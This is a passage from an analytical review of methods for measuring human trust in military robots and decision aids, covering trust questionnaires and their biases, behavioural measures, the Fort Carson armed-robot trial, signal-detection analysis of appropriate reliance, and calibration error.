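| TOAST | 9 statements | "I understand the system's limitations"; "The system performs consistently" | Theory, then surveys of military-affiliated and civilian groups |

Jian and colleagues wanted to find out what people mean by trust instead of relying on a theory. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped choose 96 relevant words. Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust between people, towards machines or in general. Then 30 people judged how similar the 30 most relevant words were to one another, which took each person 435 comparisons. The researchers used a statistical procedure to group similar words, then turned each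 group into a statement. For example, "assurance" and "confidence" became "I am confident in the system".

Participants in these studies judged words rather than a machine they had used. Jian and colleagues therefore called their scale a proposal and suggested validating it by making a system perform worse and checking that people both rate it lower and use it less. According to the expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements before publication.

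The reviewers also suspect that the word groups came from the wrong part of the study. The groups printed beside the 12 statements follow the order of the words in Jian and colleagues' diagram for trust between people, which differs from the order in their diagram for trust in machines. Unless somebody swapped the diagrams, the most popular scale for trust in machines reflects what ten people thought about trust in other people. Such a mistake may not have mattered much, because Jian and colleagues found that people associated similar words with both kinds of trust.

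Yagoda began with the parts of a human-robot team: the people, how they work together, the setting, the task and the machine. Eleven experts rated how essential various topics were within each part. Then 100 online participants watched a four-minute animation of soldiers and robots and rated how well statements such as "The operator is reliable" expressed trust in the operator. Each topic had four candidate statements, and Yagoda kept the one whose ratings most closely followed the pattern common to all four.

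This method can select statements that have little to do with trust. Participants rated how well each statement expressed trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Statements about the operator averaged nearly 6, but those about the physical environment averaged only about 4. Yagoda's rule still selected a statement about the environment because it compared the candidate statements only with each other. The experts' ratings also did little to screen out weak topics. Yagoda changed the usual formula for expert agreement but kept its passing score, so a topic could pass if five of the 11 experts rated it essential, while the original formula required nine. Some topics that failed this test, such as "supervisor", stayed on the final list.

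An evaluator can compare Schaefer's percentages with the robot's record, but cannot do that with a rating of 3 out of 7 for "The system is reliable." If operators expect a robot to malfunction 30 percent of the time and it malfunctions 5 percent of the time, they underestimate its reliability.

TOAST has four statements about understanding the system and five about its performance. Wojton and colleagues found that answers fell into these two groups among both military-affiliated and civilian participants, and that the scores predicted answers to questionnaires on related subjects. The two scores should stay separate. A soldier who knows exactly how a robot works and why it gets stuck in mud might give 7 to all four statements about understanding and 2 to all five about performance. The overall average would be (28 + 10)/9, or 4.2, slightly above the middle of the scale, although the soldier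 has a very low opinion of the robot.

### Why scores can be too high

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the scale by Jian and colleagues skews people's answers towards trust. At least 100 reports had used the scale unaltered. Some of the bias could come from its having seven favourable statements and only five unfavourable ones. Evaluators reverse the scores for the unfavourable statements before averaging, so a 6 counts as a 2. Someone who marks 6 for everything without reading would therefore score (7 × 6 + 5 × 2)/12, or 4.3, instead of a neutral 4.

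The order of the statements may also affect scores. The original form lists all five unfavourable statements first, and people who have just denied that a system is deceptive or harmful may feel inclined to praise it. Randomising the order for each person would prevent this from affecting everyone in the same way. A bias that raises all scores equally has little effect on a comparison between two robots, but it makes an average score above 4 weaker evidence that soldiers trust a robot.

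Some statements don't fit simple machines. A supply robot has no intentions, so an operator may reject "The system is deceptive" and "The system behaves in an underhanded manner" as absurd and mark 1 for both. After reversal, each counts as a 7, the highest possible trust. If the operator's other ten answers each count as 3, these two raise the average score from 3 to 3.7. The experts Yagoda consulted suggested adding a "not applicable" button for some questions, which would help here. Questions that do apply can still be unclear. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, cite research in which people defined the same words differently and found some items ambiguous. They suggest explaining the terms before people answer.

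Asking about deception makes more sense for software that gives advice. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested the scale with two groups of 270 Americans, who read short descriptions of self-driving cars, virtual assistants and other applications. In the first experiment the application performed well or badly, and in the second it showed high or low integrity, meaning whether it operates fairly and in line with the user's goals. Average trust differed between the good and bad versions by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Trust scores also predicted whether people intended to use the application, even after accounting for their age, education and general willingness to trust.

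These results show that the scale can distinguish obviously good systems from obviously bad ones, but not that it predicts what soldiers do, because participants only read about the systems and then stated their intentions on a similar form. The experiment also cast doubt on the use of a single score. When people rated applications, their answers formed two groups, one mostly about distrust and one about trust, as they had in earlier studies. Jian and colleagues had concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, since words that rated high for one rated low for the other. The two groups may have formed because people answer negative statements differently, or because they can feel trust and distrust at once, as when an operator is confident in an armed robot on a firing range but wary of standing in front of it.

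Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues view trust measures in general more favourably. They reviewed 57 measures for use in military and emergency air medicine. They recommended 28, recommended another 23 with caution and rejected six. They still call for research on how well the measures work in real operations.

### Averages and differences

As with workload ratings, the steps on a trust scale from 1 to 7 may not be equal. Moving from 2 to 4 might mean that a soldier is now willing to use a robot at all, while moving from 4 to 7 might only mean more enthusiasm. Average ratings can therefore rank robots in the wrong order. Suppose three soldiers all rate robot A at 4, but rate robot B at 2, 4 and 7. Robot B has the higher average, 4.3 against 4. But if ratings of 2, 4 and 7 stood for 10, 60 and 100 units of trust, robot A would have the higher average, 60 against 57.

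Nobody knows the true spacing between answers, and it may differ from one soldier to the next. A small difference between two averages is therefore weak evidence, even when it is statistically significant. But if nearly every soldier rates one robot above the other, the spacing doesn't matter. Evaluators should report how many people gave each answer as well as the average. The counts would also show whether a middling average comes from a crew that mostly gave middling ratings or one split between high and low.

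### An attitude that changes during the mission

Suppose a supervisor's trust in a robot stands at 80 out of 100 for most of an hour, drops to 20 when the robot nearly hits a medic, and recovers to 60 by the end. A questionnaire after the mission would record 60, and the designer would not learn how much the near miss affected the supervisor's trust.

Most studies measure trust only at the end of the experiment, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), which measured it after every decision. In each of 40 trials, its 75 participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from a decision aid, chose again and marked their trust on a line. Trust fell more after the aid's mistakes when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and rose more after its correct recommendations when the participant's first answer had been wrong. Two operators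 who see a machine make the same errors could therefore trust it to different degrees.

Asking 12 questions every few minutes would disrupt a mission. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-statement version of Jian and colleagues' scale. The shorter version detected differences in trustworthiness and predicted intentions much as the full scale did, but even three questions interrupt an operator.

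The trust a team needs also varies by task. Webb and Hunt point out that people may trust a robot enough for one task but not for another that raises moral questions. A soldier might let a robot search an empty building, for example, but want to take over if it finds a civilian who needs help. They propose lowering the robot's autonomy at such moments so that the team can continue without more trust. A trust score of 60 may therefore be high enough for one part of a mission and too low for another, so evaluators should ask how much people trust the robot to do a particular task.

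### Inferring trust from behaviour and the body

Behaviour is easier to record continuously. An operator who distrusts a robot may look at its camera feed more often, check its reports against other sources or take control sooner. Hancock and colleagues cite research in which people intervened earlier when they trusted a robot less. Earlier intervention also shortens the robot's neglect time.

People also do all of these things for reasons other than how much they trust the robot. Operators may watch a robot closely because their orders require it or they have nothing else to do. They may take over because they enjoy driving or have spotted a ditch that the robot's sensors can't detect. Little monitoring is just as ambiguous. A supervisor with six robots may ignore one because the other five need help, and an evaluator who counted glances would mistake overload for trust.

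Comparing how often an operator checks a robot in different conditions can help explain the checking. If the operator checks every 10 seconds in mud, where the robot often gets stuck, but only every minute on a good road, the operator is probably responding to a known weakness. Checking every 10 seconds on both surfaces would fit better with general distrust or a standing order to watch the screen. The evaluator can find out which by reading the orders and, after the run, asking the operator about a few recorded moments.

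Webb and Hunt cite a 2024 eye-tracking study that linked trust in an autonomous agent to where people look, how long their gaze rests on one point, their pupil size and how wide their eyes are open. But pupils also widen in dim light and during mental effort, drowsy people close their eyes, and a display can hold a person's gaze because it is hard to read. To use these signals as evidence of trust, an evaluator would at least have to keep lighting, workload and display constant while varying the robot's reliability.

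Webb and Hunt also propose measuring how closely a person's movements synchronise with those of a nearby robot. A robot could estimate this during a mission without asking the person questions or having them wear special glasses. However, a narrow corridor or an order to stay close to the robot can make a person move in step with it whether or not they trust it.

### Do behaviour and questionnaires agree?

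Porter and Fealing tested whether TOAST scores match people's behavior. They asked 294 online participants to sort live cartridges from empty casings, either by hand or by leaving the job to an automated system called Helper. Helper was right 90 percent of the time for half of the participants and 60 percent of the time for the other half. In the last part, participants decided whether to hand four objects at a time over to Helper, with a penalty of between 1 and 100 points for each mistake. The share who chose to sort by hand rose from 56 percent at the lowest penalty to about two-thirds at the higher ones.

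TOAST scores were practically unrelated to the measure of reliance, with a correlation of −0.03 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Porter and Fealing measured reliance by how steeply each participant's use of manual sorting rose with the penalty. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero, so this measure can't distinguish complete reliance from none. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether people with higher trust scores handed over more of the work, and it isn't strong evidence against the questionnaire.

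The scores responded to Helper's quality. After the first part of the experiment, they had fallen among people with the poor Helper but not among those with the good one. After the last part, they had fallen in both groups, even though the good Helper had not changed. Porter and Fealing suggest that people may have disliked being unable to change their minds after each object. If so, the rules for using a machine can alone lower its trust score.

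Participants also had little to lose apart from points and a bonus of up to a dollar, whereas a soldier walking behind a mine-clearing robot could be killed if it misses a mine. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of experimental methods, warns that experiments do not fully include three elements of trust: vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude. When nothing important depends on the machine, people may hand it the work just to finish sooner, rather than because they trust it.

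The evidence so far doesn't justify replacing questionnaires with measures of behaviour, or the reverse. When the two give different results, the reason may be more useful than either result. For example, if an operator reports high trust but keeps taking control from the robot, the designer should check whether the robot is too slow before trying to make it more reliable.

### What makes people trust a robot

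Useful trust scores should depend on how well the robot works. Hancock and colleagues combined the results of 19 papers published between 1996 and 2010 to see what trust in robots depends on. Some papers reported correlations. Others compared groups, and for these Hancock and colleagues used Cohen's d, which, like Hedges' g, expresses the difference between two group means as a number of standard deviations.

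| Influence on trust | Correlation | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| All influences together | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Robot | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Robot's performance, such as reliability | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot's attributes, such as appearance and personality | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Person | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Environment, including the team and the task | 0.11 | 0.47 |

Performance had the strongest link with trust, but a correlation of 0.34 means that it accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in trust (0.34 squared). Two operators who see the same performance may therefore still give very different ratings. The experiments also suggest that appearance and personality affect trust, so an evaluator who compares a prototype in a neat casing with one covered in loose cables may partly be measuring the effect of the casing.

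Some of these figures come from only two experiments each. Two experiments measured the effect of performance, and another two looked at characteristics of the person, with results of 0.01 and −0.88. Those two results can average −0.02 only if almost all of the weight falls on the first, so the printed average may contain an error. Hancock and colleagues also write that the uncertainty around the correlation for the environment includes zero, although their table gives a range from 0.02 to 0.20. A 2021 update by Hancock and a different group of co-authors added later studies and found significant influences in all three categories, including the person, so the earlier figures are not good evidence that experience or personality makes no difference to trust.

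The 2011 analysis excluded studies of decision aids because robots differ from them in many ways, such as being able to move, so its figures don't apply to the commander's planning software at the river.

### The Fort Carson live-fire trial

In 2020 the US Army tested armed robotic vehicles with soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, describe how they measured trust there. Of the twelve soldiers who took part, four trained to operate two modified armoured vehicles and eight trained as operators and gunners of the robotic vehicles. The soldiers commanded the robotic vehicles from inside the armoured ones. They practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles before firing live ammunition.

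Four crews each completed seven firing tasks, needing 70 out of 100 points to qualify on each. Two crews qualified on all seven, one on six, and the least experienced crew on three, mainly because it was slow to find and hit targets.

Brewer and colleagues used three questionnaires. The first covered the systems that show soldiers their surroundings, such as all-round cameras, and the second covered the robotic vehicles. The third contained 13 questions about using the equipment during the firing. The table gives average ratings from the first two.

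| Role | Trust in the camera systems (0–100) | Robot is trustworthy (1–7) | Robot's autonomous capability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, armoured vehicle | 52.3 | – | – |
| Gunner, armoured vehicle | 42.9 | – | – |
| Operator, robotic vehicle | 25.9 | 1.57 | 1.43 |
| Gunner, robotic vehicle | 50.6 | 3.50 | 2.00 |

Trust was low, and lowest among the people who drove the robots. In discussions after the exercises, soldiers mentioned safety, reliability, unfamiliar equipment and systems that failed without a clear explanation. They also did many tasks by hand despite substantial training. This may reflect distrust, but the robots also had technical faults and, for safety, a speed limit in autonomous mode. A crew in a hurry might have driven by hand even if it had trusted the robot.

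Individual ratings varied widely. The robot operators' trust in the cameras averaged 25.9, with a standard deviation of 32.6. Since nobody could give a rating below zero, there were probably many ratings close to zero and a few high ones. The gunners also rated autonomous driving, although they did not use it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners' opinions. If so, the ratings from the two members of a crew are not independent, and an evaluator should collect them before the two talk to each other.

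Brewer and colleagues also transcribed four firing runs and used software to count types of words. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", made up 6 to 8 percent of the crews' words in most runs but only about 4 percent in the run with the lowest score, compared with 2.7 percent in ordinary language. Brewer and colleagues think such words may indicate how well a team is working and perhaps help to measure trust. With only four transcripts, this is still an idea to test. A simpler explanation is that a crew that can't find its targets has less to say about seeing them.

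The paper is about team trust, but its questionnaires covered equipment and how to use it, not how much crew members trusted one another. Brewer and colleagues also didn't compare each crew's trust with its firing score, which might have shown whether the weakest crew trusted its robot least. Because the crews did so much by hand, the good scores don't prove that the soldiers should have trusted the robots more. The trial does give a credible picture of how one small group felt about early prototypes, and the discussions explained the low ratings better than the numbers could.

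Army researchers have since tried to write a questionnaire specifically for weapons. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that general scales miss what matters about trusting a weapon in battle. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop war game to live firing. The soldiers compared an AI system with a human comrade at tasks such as staying concealed, providing covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. In some exercises, they answered the questions before training, after training and after missions.

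The first version of the questionnaire did not work well. The answers formed four groups, and one of them combined favourable statements about trust in a way that Mezzacappa and colleagues could not explain. They concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, and blamed some confusing questions and others that asked about two things at once. Equipment failures also caused problems, and one live exercise ended when all three drones had broken. If soldiers lost trust in the drones after that, they would have good reason to, and a sound questionnaire should record the change.

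## Judging whether people rely on the machine when they should

In *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) argue that trust should match a robot's abilities rather than be as high as possible. For example, a training course that restored soldiers' trust in drones that keep breaking down would make them worse operators. Reliance should also match a machine's abilities. Overreliance means following a machine, or leaving it alone, when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its advice or overriding it when it is right.

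An evaluator can't tell from how often people use a machine whether they rely on it too much or too little. Ososky and colleagues give the example of a soldier who always sends a robot to deal with a bomb, no matter how confident the soldier is of being able to disarm it. On a patrol among civilians, the same soldier might take the lead. The soldier chooses differently because the tasks carry different risks, and both choices may be right. To judge reliance, an evaluator therefore has to know when the machine was right and how serious each kind of mistake would have been.

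### Advice right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Suppose planning software recommends 100 shortcuts for supply robots. Eighty recommendations are right because the shortcut is passable, and 20 are wrong because it ends in a bog. Operator A accepts 76 of the right recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones. Operator B accepts 68 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones.

| Recommendation | Accepted | Rejected |
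|---|---|---|
| Right (80) | Justified acceptance: A 76, B 68 | Underreliance: A 4, B 12 |
| Wrong (20) | Overreliance: A 16, B 4 | Justified rejection: A 4, B 16 |

Operator A accepts 92 percent of the recommendations and operator B accepts 72 percent. Correct reliance is the share of all recommendations that an operator handles correctly, by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one. It is (76 + 4)/100 = 80 percent for A and (68 + 16)/100 = 84 percent for B. A would also have scored 80 percent by accepting every recommendation without looking.

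Many researchers still report how often people agree with a machine. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Eight of them also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

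Correct reliance is a better score, but it depends on the software as well as the operator. If 95 of the 100 recommendations were right and each operator accepted the same shares of right and wrong ones as before, A would score 91 percent and B 85 percent, reversing their order. Evaluators therefore can't compare scores from trials where the machine's accuracy differed.

### Discrimination and bias

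An operator may accept bad advice because it looks like good advice, or because they habitually accept nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes these two causes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who must spot an AI system's wrong outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used the same approach to study how people take advice.

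The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong ones. Discrimination, written d′, is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Bias, written c, is the general tendency to accept or reject advice:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.95) is 1.64.

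| Operator | H | F | Discrimination (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76/80 = 0.95 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| B | 68/80 = 0.85 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 1.88 | −0.10 |

A discrimination of zero means that an operator accepts wrong advice as often as right advice. A negative bias means the operator tends to accept advice, and a positive bias means they tend to reject it. B is much better than A at telling good shortcuts from bad ones and has almost no bias, while A has a strong tendency to accept.

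These figures are imprecise. B's false alarm rate comes from only 20 wrong recommendations, and 4 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. Better software makes this problem worse, because it gives fewer wrong recommendations from which to estimate the rate. The formulas also fail when an operator accepts all or none of the correct recommendations, or all or none of the wrong ones, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Evaluators then have to adjust the counts slightly. Finally, the formulas assume that how convincing the advice looks is normally distributed, with the same spread for good and bad advice.

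### What each mistake costs

Suppose accepting a bad shortcut loses 10 points, because the robot is lost in the bog, and rejecting a good one loses 1 point, because of the detour. A loses 16 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 164 points and B loses 4 × 10 + 12 × 1 = 52. Rejecting every shortcut would lose only 80, so A would do better without the software.

Now suppose the software warns of mines instead, and 80 of its 100 warnings are right. A person loses 1 point for accepting a false warning, because of the delay, and 10 points for rejecting a true one. With the same pattern of answers, A loses 16 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 56 points and B loses 4 × 1 + 12 × 10 = 124. Someone who accepted every warning would lose 20 points, less than either A or B.

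Appropriate reliance therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A's pattern is better whenever rejecting good advice does more than one and a half times as much harm as accepting bad advice. Evaluators should agree with commanders on how to weigh the two errors before the trial, because anyone who sets the weights afterwards can decide which pattern scores better.

The best bias depends on the stakes, but good discrimination helps in both cases. If B kept the same discrimination but leaned towards accepting as strongly as A does, B would accept on average 78.8 of the true mine warnings and 12.4 of the false ones. That would cut B's loss from 124 points to about 24, less than half of A's. An instruction such as "if in doubt, stop" might be enough. A's problem with the shortcuts is harder to solve, because A can't reject many more bad shortcuts without also rejecting many good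 ones.

People who are equally accurate can still differ in bias. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time, some explored the evidence with its help but got no recommendation, and some worked alone. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before reporting a theme. Their criterion, c, was lower than that of people working alone by 0.19 when the AI gave only a recommendation and by 0.34 when it also explained the recommendation.

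In this experiment, c describes how readily people reported a theme, not how readily they accepted advice. People working alone were strongly inclined to say there was no theme, with a c of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved those who received them closer to neutral. Benk and Miller regard this shift as a hidden bias that undermines human oversight. If soldiers were searching pictures for enemy vehicles, the same shift would mean fewer missed vehicles and more false alarms. Whether that is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

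### What the person would have decided alone

An operator who accepts a bad shortcut may not have been following the software at all. The operator may have looked at the map and made the same mistake independently. To find out, the evaluator has to ask for a decision before showing the advice and then let the operator revise it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative cases, in which either the person's first decision or the advice is wrong but not both, into four outcomes:

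| First decision | Advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Two rates summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of second-row cases in which the person switches, and relative self-reliance is the share of first-row cases in which the person doesn't switch.

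Suppose operator A had first judged each shortcut from the map, before seeing the advice. Of the 76 good shortcuts that A accepted, A had already chosen 66 and switched to the other 10 after seeing the advice. A wrongly rejected another 4 good shortcuts both times. Relative AI reliance is therefore 10/14, or 71 percent. Of the 16 bad shortcuts that A accepted, A had already chosen 10 and switched to the other 6. A correctly rejected another 4 bad shortcuts both times, so relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40 percent. All 16 accepted bad shortcuts counted as overreliance in the simpler table, but the advice changed A's mind in only 6 of them. The advice also led A to correct 10 mistakes, so A's accuracy rose from 76 to 80 percent.

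Most researchers now collect a first decision before showing people the machine's advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. This has drawbacks in a military trial, because it takes time and because people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it than people who see the advice straight away. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used participants without special knowledge of the task, so the results may not apply to trained operators.

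When people disagree with an AI, they often keep their own answer even if it is wrong. Berger and colleagues analysed 10 datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77 percent of the time, and people disagreed with it in about a third of cases. When they disagreed and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time. Counting the adoption of a right answer as a hit and of a wrong one as a false alarm, the rates are 0.34 and 0.20. These give a discrimination of about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and tended to reject both.

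The AI correctly disagreed with people in about 21 of every 100 cases and wrongly disagreed in about 13. By sometimes switching to the AI's answer, people corrected about 7 mistakes and made fewer than 3 new ones, a net gain of between 4 and 5. If they had always switched, they would have corrected about 21 and made about 13, a net gain of about 8. The acceptance rates are partly estimates because in four of the datasets different people worked with and without the AI. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the main danger is always automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

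Berger and colleagues compared taking an AI's advice with a method in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. This method was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. Discrimination and bias help explain what advice-takers would have had to change to match this accuracy. In judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, people alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, so accepting more advice would have been enough. In judging whether book reviews were positive, people alone were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent, and advice-takers would have needed to become much better at telling good advice from bad. Explanations from the AI did not consistently improve discrimination.

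### Overriding an armed robot

Because a robot that acts by itself gives no advice to accept or reject, its operator relies on it by leaving it alone, and evaluators record when the operator takes over. In *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007) studied these overrides using a simulation that a private company had developed with US Army funding.

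Freedy and colleagues had twelve young adults, most of them experienced gamers, each control a simulated armed ground vehicle that had to clear a route by destroying six attackers. The vehicle could aim and fire by itself, with low, medium or high competence. Operators could select a target by hand, turn the vehicle towards it or drive closer to improve the vehicle's accuracy. The researchers told them to take over only if they thought it would shorten the mission. After about an hour and a half of training, each operator completed five missions at each level of competence.

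Missions took longest with the least competent vehicle, but those times fell over the five trials. Freedy and colleagues think this is probably because operators learned to compensate by driving it closer to the enemy. Operators' workload ratings for this vehicle also fell, to the level of the other two. With the medium vehicle, times hardly improved. Freedy and colleagues suggest that people adapt more easily to a machine with obvious faults than to one whose behavior is hard to interpret. But missions with the medium vehicle were shorter to begin with, so there was less room for improvement.

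Operators who started with the least competent vehicle later drove the better ones by hand more than those who started with the most competent one. This looks like underreliance left over from a bad first impression, although only two people used the vehicles in each of the six possible orders. An evaluator who wants to know how much soldiers will rely on a new robot should therefore find out which robots they have used before.

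Trust in the least competent vehicle rose from 58 to 78 on a 100-point scale, although its competence never changed. Trust in the other two stayed at about 85 and 90. Freedy and colleagues conclude that operators who know a vehicle will make mistakes come to trust it to make them. The operators may also have been rating their joint results with the vehicle, which had improved. In either case, an evaluator who saw only the trust scores might have thought the vehicle was getting better.

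### The expected-loss measure

Freedy and colleagues also wanted a measure of trust that didn't depend on ratings. They reasoned that a rational operator takes over when leaving the robot alone would be costly, and they proposed a score called relative expected loss, or REL:

REL = Σ (Pᵢ × Cᵢ) / K, summed over trials i = 1 to n

Here n is the number of trials and K is the number of times the operator overrides the robot. Pᵢ × Cᵢ is the expected loss from leaving the robot in control in trial i. Freedy and colleagues don't define P and C separately, but they most naturally mean the probability that the robot fails and the loss if it does.

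Suppose a supply robot makes ten runs, and a failure on any run would lose 100 points. On each of five runs along a road, the chance of failure is 2 percent, so the expected loss is 2 points. On each of five runs through mud, the chance is 18 percent and the expected loss is 18 points. The operator's REL is the total expected loss, 100 points, divided by the number of times the operator overrides the robot. Five overrides give a REL of 20, and 20 overrides give a REL of 5. A high value suggests too much trust and a low value too little, but the evaluator needs a standard for what counts as high or low. Freedy and colleagues propose using an expert's behaviour.

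The score is undefined for an operator who never intervenes, who may be the most overtrusting of all. It also ignores when the overrides happen. An operator who takes over five times in the mud and one who takes over five times on the road both score 20, although only the first is responding to the danger. Finally, the score leaves out the operator's own mistakes. If the robot has an 18 percent chance of getting stuck in mud and the operator has a 30 percent chance, the operator should not take over. Ososky and colleagues likewise note that a robot may do part of a task badly and a person may do it even worse.

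To test the idea, Freedy and colleagues plotted expected loss against overrides for one person who controlled the vehicle at many levels of competence. The trials fell into three groups, which they labelled overtrust, undertrust and proper trust. They did no statistical analysis and presented the groups as concepts to test later. They state that they calculated expected loss with the formula above, which already divides by the number of overrides. Trials with many overrides would therefore tend to have a low expected loss, and trials with few overrides a high one, whatever the operator was thinking. Arithmetic alone could produce the undertrust and overtrust groups.

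An evaluator can avoid these problems by comparing each decision to override with the expected loss at that moment. In the example, a sensible operator would take over more often in the mud than on the road, provided the operator drives better than the robot in mud. The comparison requires a good estimate of how likely the robot is to fail on each kind of ground, which has to come from runs without an operator.

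### Calibration error

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a machine matches the machine's reliability. The simplest measure, calibration error, is the difference between the two, ignoring whether trust is too high or too low. If an operator's trust is 60 out of 100 and the robot completes 80 percent of its runs, the error is 20.

This calculation is weak because trust ratings and reliability share no natural scale. A rating of 60 doesn't mean that the operator expects the robot to succeed 60 percent of the time. Converting ratings to a 100-point scale can also be arbitrary. On a trust scale from 1 to 7, a rating of 4 is halfway up, or 50 out of 100, but it is also four-sevenths of the maximum, or 57. For a robot that is 80 percent reliable, the first conversion gives an error of 30 and the second an error of 23.

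A computer simulation shows how much the choice of scale matters. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) simulates five people and five robots doing tasks together. The people's trust rises or falls by fixed rules as the robots succeed or fail. Kalluri ran each of five scenarios 50 times. The last column of the table is calculated from Kalluri's averages.

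| Scenario | Robot reliability setting (%) | Average trust | Tasks completed successfully (%) | Calibration error | Gap between trust and task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 58.6 | 50.8 | 11.45 | 7.9 |
| Trust recovery | 90 | 38.2 | 63.8 | 52.05 | 25.6 |
| High workload | 70 | 61.4 | 50.9 | 8.93 | 10.5 |
| Unreliable robot | 40 | 73.2 | 33.4 | 33.20 | 39.8 |
| Optimal | 82 | 62.6 | 57.0 | 19.54 | 5.6 |

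The scenario with the worst calibration error, trust recovery, also had the highest task success. Kalluri attributes this to the robots explaining themselves and communicating well, which let people check their actions without having to trust them. A simpler explanation is that these robots were the most reliable. When Kalluri varied one setting at a time, reliability accounted for 93 percent of the variation in task success, while explanation and communication accounted for no more than 3 percent each. Poor calibration may still be harmful, but the result shows that good robots can make up for it, at least in a model where trust has little effect on the work.

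Kalluri's calibration errors almost exactly equal the gaps between average trust and the reliability setting. If trust is compared with task success instead, the unreliable robot has the worst calibration and the "optimal" team the best. The baseline team changes from trusting too little (58.6 against 70) to trusting too much (58.6 against 50.8), although nothing about the simulated people has changed. The errors also don't show whether trust was too high or too low. The team with an error of 33 trusted bad robots too much, which is probably more dangerous than trusting good robots too little, as the team with an error of 52 did.

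The unreliable robots were also the most trusted, but this is weak evidence about real people. These robots' simulated teammates started with a trust level of 70, compared with 20 or 50 in the other scenarios. In every scenario, total gains in trust exceeded total losses, contrary to the research Kalluri based the model on. Four of the eight influences on trust that Kalluri checked fell outside the range found in human studies.

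A forecast gives trust and reliability the same unit, as the percentages in Schaefer's questionnaire do. The evaluator might ask, "How many of the next 20 runs over this ground will the robot finish without help?" and then count how many it finishes. Separate forecasts for different conditions are important, because an average can hide large errors. If the robot finishes 18 runs on the road and 10 in the mud, an operator who always answers 14 is right on average but will trust it too much in the mud. Forecasts measure only what people expect of the robot, so they don't replace a trust questionnaire.

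How reliable people think a machine is also depends on its past performance. Ososky and colleagues describe an experiment in which a diagnostic aid's accuracy fell from 100 to 80 percent. People then rated it as less reliable than others rated an aid that had been 80 percent accurate all along. An evaluator who updates a robot's software during a trial may therefore find poor calibration caused by the change rather than by the robot's present performance.

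### Enough trust for the task

Much research on trust in robots is about how to restore it after a mistake, for instance with an apology or an explanation. Webb and Hunt instead propose aiming for sufficient trust, which they call "trust satisficing". A team can raise trust that is too low for the task, reduce trust that is too high by warning of the robot's limits, or give the person more control so that the task requires less trust.

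An experiment that Webb and Hunt describe shows why restoring trust can be the wrong aim. Each of 22 people searched a large room with two robots, and the experimenters deliberately interrupted communication. One participant complained, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." An apology might have raised that person's trust, but it would not have made the radio link more reliable. A better response would be to plan the search so that nobody's safety depends on the link.

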